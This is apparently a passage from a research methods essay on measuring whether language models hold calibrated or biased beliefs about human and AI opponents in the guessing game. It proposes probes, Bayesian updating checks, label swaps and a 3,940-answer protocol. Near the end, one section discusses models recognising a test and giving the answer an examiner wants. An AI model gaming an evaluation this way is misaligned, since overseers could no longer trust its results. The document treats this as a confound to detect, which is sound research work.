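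A model's answers may still differ from the information in its internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from that activity. In four of five tasks, the probes' estimates of hidden facts about a game were more accurate than the model's answers. In repeated two-move games, acting on the probes' estimates would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of cases. The prompts for those moves required a single letter with no reasoning, so the gap may be smaller for models that reason first.

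An ordinary probe could also hide a bias. Researchers train it to predict the truth, so if a model consistently places humans 10 points too high, the probe can learn to subtract 10. A safer design would train the probe on games with unlabeled opponents, then apply it to the same games with labels added. If adding a label changed the probe's reading, it would have changed something related to the model's belief.

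A good move is weak evidence that a model has a correct belief about its opponent if the model would have made the same move without that belief. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, correct beliefs about the opponent mattered more when the best move was to cooperate than when it was to defect, because the model already preferred defecting when it was unsure. A guess of 0 may be a similar default against AIs, so the test should include AI opponents against which 0 is clearly the wrong guess.

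### Known choices and two-player games

If a model can't find a winning guess when it knows everyone else's, its guesses when it doesn't know them are weak evidence of its beliefs about the other players. Barak and Costa-Gomes gave students the other players' numbers, and 69 of the 72 won when they had two opponents. A researcher can test a model in an 18-player guessing game by listing the other 17 numbers and varying their average. The guess that exactly hits the target, which depends partly on that guess, rises by 0.65 points for each extra point in the others' average. Teo used a similar design in the public goods game, collecting 20 answers for each of eleven stated averages.

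The researcher should also attribute the same list to humans in half the prompts and to AIs in the other half. Nothing is left to predict, so both calibrated and biased models should give the same answer under either label. If the answer still changes with the label, the cause must be a habitual response to the word or a preference about who wins.

The two-player game is a similar check, because 0 is the best choice under either label. But a model may answer 0 only because it has memorised the famous solution. Changing p to four-thirds tests for this, because the higher guess then always wins and the best choice is 100.

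Passing these tests makes it reasonable to treat a model's other guesses as evidence of what it expects, but doesn't show that the model is calibrated.

### The same history under two labels

A label should affect a model's guess most when the prompt contains no other information about the opponents. To test this, a researcher can show the model some of its opponents' earlier guesses, attribute the same numbers to humans in one prompt and to AIs in another, and ask for a guess in a new game. Both prompts should include the fact that the opponents have not seen any results, because otherwise the model also has to predict what they learned.

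In a simple version of Bayes' rule, the player's estimate of the opponents' average is

estimate = k/(n + k) × starting expectation + n/(n + k) × observed average,

where n is the number of guesses observed and k is the number of guesses that the starting expectation is worth. The right k is the variance of individual guesses divided by the variance of averages between groups. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 20 and group averages one of about 8, as in the 17 human groups compared earlier, k is about 6. So for a player who knows those results, the word "humans" should count for about as much as six observed guesses.

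Suppose a player first expects guesses of 36 from humans and 9 from AIs, uses a k of 6 for both, and then sees guesses that average 22.

| Guesses observed | Weight on the evidence | Estimate if labeled human | Estimate if labeled AI | Gap between the best guesses in a large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 50% | 29.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| 18 | 75% | 25.5 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
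| 54 | 90% | 23.4 | 20.7 | 1.8 |

The gap should shrink roughly like this in a model that uses evidence properly. If it is still 15 points after 54 guesses, the model is giving the label too much weight and the evidence too little. However, a mistaken starting expectation also fades as evidence accumulates, so only a comparison with real guesses can show whether the model was right at the start.

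The correct k for AIs may be different. Eighteen guesses from copies of one model are closer to one observation than to 18 independent ones, so the prompt should specify whether the guesses come from copies.

Slow updating can also be mistaken for bias against humans. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compared changes in models' beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. By round 10 of the two-move games, the beliefs decoded from the models followed the rule less than half as closely as they had at the start, and the changes had become too small. A model like this would be slow to revise any expectation, including one about AIs. Bias against humans in particular would show up as slower updating when the opponent is labelled human than when it is labelled an AI. The same study found that the opponent's first and last moves were the easiest to recover from a model's internal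 activity, so researchers should also shuffle the game history.

Researchers can control the strength of the evidence as well as its amount. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* shows the model 30 past choices by an opponent with a fixed level of reasoning, generated by quantal response with a precision parameter, lambda. When lambda is high, nearly all 30 choices are the best response for that level, which makes the level obvious. When lambda is low, the choices are scattered and the model should rely more on its starting expectation. Each history should go into a new conversation so that the model can't carry over what it learned from an earlier one. Similarly, Sohail and colleagues had each run of a model face only one level of opponent, although their human players faced all three.

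### Different kinds of people

An accurate model of people should predict different guesses from game theorists and schoolchildren. To test this, the researcher describes ten or more human groups with known averages to the model, collects its guesses against each group, and plots them against the best possible guesses. With full information, the points would lie on a line through zero with a slope of 1. A model that makes the same guess for every group would have a slope of 0, and one that exaggerates the differences between groups would have a slope above 1. If the slope is 1 but every guess is 5 points too high, the model underrates people in general.

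In the preprint by Alekseenko and colleagues, GPT-4o's guesses against economics students and a game theory audience had a slope of 2.6. Two groups are far too few for a firm estimate, but a slope that steep across ten groups would be good evidence of a stereotype.

A slope below 1 is harder to interpret, because a forecaster who isn't sure how chess players differ from students should keep the two predictions close together. A perfectly calibrated model may therefore have a slope of only 0.6. To allow for this, the researcher can ask the model for predicted averages and reverse the comparison, checking whether groups it expects to average 10 points more actually do so, at least approximately. If they average only 5 points more, the model exaggerates the difference between groups.

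Noise in the human data also flattens the first slope. With 16 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, a group's average has a standard error of 5 points, so larger groups should get more weight. Some of the groups should also be new, so that no model could have memorized their results.

### The precision attributed to each group

To apply Weizsäcker's model to an AI, a researcher would estimate the precision of the AI's own play and the separate precisions it attributes to humans and to AIs.

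The Left-or-Right game used earlier to illustrate Weizsäcker's model can measure the precision an AI attributes to its opponent. The researcher raises the sure amount, previously fixed at 8, step by step until the AI prefers it to a payment of 10 that depends on the opponent going Left. If the AI switches at 7.3, it is acting as if the opponent goes Left 73% of the time, which corresponds to a precision of 1.0.

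Real people and AI models then have to play the opponent's part. If 73% of the people go Left, a model that switches at 7.3 against people is right about them. If 90% go Left, their precision is 2.2, and the model underestimates it. The difference between the model's switching points against people and against AI shows only that it distinguishes the two groups.

A cautious model would take the sure amount too early, which would look like bias against every opponent. To correct for this, the researcher can replace the opponent with a machine that plays Left with a stated probability, and see whether the model switches where it should. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that some models prefer certain letters as answers, so the researcher should vary the names of the moves. Estimates from several games are comparable only if the researcher first puts the payoffs on a common scale.

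### New games and new wordings

A model could learn "22 for people, 0 for perfect reasoners" from textbooks and pass some of these tests without predicting anyone. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models retrieve the standard solutions to famous games, whereas people fall short of those solutions because their capacity to compute is limited. In this theory, a person's choice is the strategic answer plus a deviation, and a model's deviation in a famous game is close to zero. Teo proposes four tests of whether a deviation has the structure of human play:

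| Test | What to measure | Expected in people |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on conditions | Whether the deviation changes with the game, the stakes, the framing or how identifiable the opponent is | A statistically significant effect |
| Asymmetry | The skewness of the deviations | Above 0.5 in size, in the direction that a proposed cause predicts |
| Dependence on the past | Whether a player's last choice predicts the next one, given the state of the game | Yes |
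| Stability under rewording | Variation across at least five versions of the prompt with the same meaning | A standard deviation below 20% of the mean |

These tests distinguish human-like deviations from model-like ones, but they do not measure whether a model is right about people. Their results also depend on which answer counts as strategic. If it is the equilibrium of 0, Kim's typical model deviates by 20 points against humans and 0 against AIs. If it is the best response to a large crowd of ordinary students, the deviation against humans is −4.5 points. Teo allows baselines other than equilibrium, so a researcher has to choose one before seeing the data.

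Two of the measures can also mislead in the guessing game. Nobody can guess below 0, so a model that usually guesses 0 and occasionally 20 has skewed guesses whatever the cause. The 20% limit on variation between rewordings is sensible for guesses around 20, where it allows a standard deviation of 4 points. For guesses near 0, the limit should be a number of points instead, because even practically identical guesses can exceed 20%. For example, if four wordings produce 0 and one produces 1, the standard deviation is more than twice the mean.

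Teo's proposal to use new games is more useful here. Before the experiment, researchers would search public sources of training text, such as Common Crawl and GitHub, to confirm that the exact payoffs and names do not appear in them. One candidate is a game in which the target is half the average guess, plus 10. If everyone guesses 20, the target is also 20, so that is the equilibrium. A model that expects AIs to reason perfectly should guess 20 against them, and one that recalls the solution to the usual game may guess 0. Games with a similar structure already exist, so the search would have to cover those too. Researchers would also have to run the game with new human players to find the right guess against people.

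One test is to change the rules of a familiar game. A calibrated model would adjust to the new rules and do about as well as in the original game. A biased model would too, but it would err in the same direction in both games. If a model does well only in the original game, its success there probably came from memory.

### A task with nothing to predict

A researcher can test for a preference for one group by asking the model to divide money between a human and an AI, neither of whom can respond. A model whose only bias is a mistaken belief about human guesses should divide the money as a calibrated model would. The researcher should vary the order of the recipients and also explain in the prompt what each can do with the money, since a model may give an AI less only because it assumes an AI can't spend it.

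An unequal split does not prove that the same preference affects the guesses. The lists of known numbers can help check this. If a model finds the winning guess for other lists but misses it when the list belongs to humans, it may be letting the humans win.

### One protocol for a model that guesses 20 and 0

To combine the tests, a researcher has to describe the opponents precisely. Here, the humans are students playing for money for the first time, and the AIs are ten current models, listed by name. Every game has 18 players except the two-player games.

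The researcher recruits 360 students. Half believe that all their opponents are human, and the other half know that one of the 18 players is an AI. They also play the new game and the Left-or-Right game, and see no results until the end. Each of the ten AI models makes 100 guesses. The model under study then answers these questions, each in a new conversation:

| Part | Conditions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
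| Guesses | 3 labels (humans, AIs, none) × 5 wordings × 40 | 600 |
| Stated distributions | 3 labels × 100 | 300 |
| Known choices | 2 labels × 11 lists × 20 | 440 |
| Two-player games | 2 labels × 2 values of p × 50 | 200 |
| Label and history | 2 labels × 10 histories × 50 | 1,000 |
| Kinds of people | 10 groups × 50 | 500 |
| Attributed precision | Humans, AIs or machine × 10 sure amounts × 20 | 600 |
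| New game | 2 labels × 100 | 200 |
| Dividing money | 1 task × 100 | 100 |

There are 3,940 answers in total. One of the ten histories is empty, and the other nine combine each of three lengths (6, 18 and 54 guesses) with each of three averages.

With 180 students in each condition and a standard deviation of 20, the best guess against them has a standard error of about 1 point. Kim's reported effect sizes imply that individual models' guesses had standard deviations of roughly 1 to 10 points. Even at 10, the average of 200 guesses has a standard error of 0.7. The two standard errors together give a margin of error of about 2.3 points, provided that different wordings produce similar guesses.

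The researcher also has to decide in advance how large an error matters, because a small study can miss a real bias. A reasonable rule is to call a model calibrated only if the whole margin of error lies within 5 points of the best guess.

| Verdict | Guesses | Stated averages | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated about both groups | Within 5 points of both best guesses | Close to both real averages | The effect of the label fades with evidence, and guesses follow the kind of people described |
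| Underrates humans | Too high against humans | Too high for humans | Attributes too little precision to humans |
| Overrates AIs | Too low against AIs | Too low for AIs | Attributes too much precision to AIs |
| Clings to the label | May be good at first | May be good at first | A large gap remains after 54 observed guesses |
| Recalls two numbers | Good only in the familiar game | Often don't fit the guesses | Repeats 20 and 0 when the rules change |
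| Prefers one group | Don't fit the stated beliefs | Accurate | The label changes guesses against known choices, and the money is split unequally |

If the students who expect only human opponents average 36.7, the best guess is 24.0, and the model's guess of 20 is 4 points too low, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 6.3. The model would then be overrating these students, possibly by enough to matter. It would be underrating them only if they averaged less than 30.6.

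The accuracy of the guess of 0 against AIs depends just as much on what the ten other models guess. If their guesses average 1, then 0 is less than a point too low, but if they average 12, the best guess is 7.8 and the model overrates them by a clear margin.

More than one verdict can apply to the same model. It might predict students' guesses accurately, overrate other AIs and be slow to revise either expectation. If its guesses don't fit its stated beliefs, and it also guesses badly when told the other players' choices, the sensible conclusion is that its guesses don't reveal what it believes.

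### Models that recognize a test

The guessing game is famous, so a model may recognise it and give the answer it predicts an examiner wants. That could be the textbook 0 or, if the model infers that it is being tested for prejudice, a guess based on a flattering estimate of human reasoning. Either would make its guesses weak evidence of how it treats people elsewhere.

Presenting the game as ordinary work would help. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* repeated some of its games as financial decisions and as a search for a corporate spy, and found the same gap between what models stated and what probes could recover. For the guessing game, the model could advise a client entering a pricing competition with the same rules. The researcher can also compare answers whose written reasoning mentions a test with answers whose reasoning doesn't. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning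 it, so similar results in the disguised and undisguised versions would be reassuring but not conclusive.

### Old data and people who react to AI

Recorded human guesses cost little to use but may be out of date. Those that Huang and colleagues used come from 2015 to 2023, so most predate ChatGPT. Students' first guesses seem to have changed little since the 1990s, but people who have since discussed the game with a chatbot may guess differently. The records are also public, so a model may have trained on them. The protocol calls for new players to avoid both problems.

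Recorded players also can't react to the model. This doesn't matter in the first round, but in a longer game the model's guess would change the average that the other players see, and that would change their next guesses.

People may also play differently when they know an AI is present. If two human opponents lowered their average guess from 29 to 23, as students did against chatbots in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, the best guess for an AI playing with them would fall from 16.6 to 13.1. A model that guessed 16.6 would seem to underrate people, even if its only mistake was not predicting how they would react to it.

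The size of this reaction varies between games. *Not Yet* found little evidence that people changed their Colonel Blotto strategies when language models joined the tournament. By contrast, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people became less trusting, less fair and less cooperative when they learned that the second player was GPT.

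To measure how people react to an AI partner, researchers have to change who people think they are playing while keeping everything else the same. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person, with the same software and payoffs. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), researchers changed only the partner's description, telling people that an AI agent was a human, a rule-based program or a language model. This isolates the effect of the label, but it requires deceiving the participants.

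The protocol avoids deception by putting an AI in half of the students' groups and telling them so. The model's prompt must then include what the students know. The correct answer may differ between "You are playing against 17 students who think everyone is human" and "you are playing against 17 students who know that one player is an AI", and Kim's prompt could be read either way.
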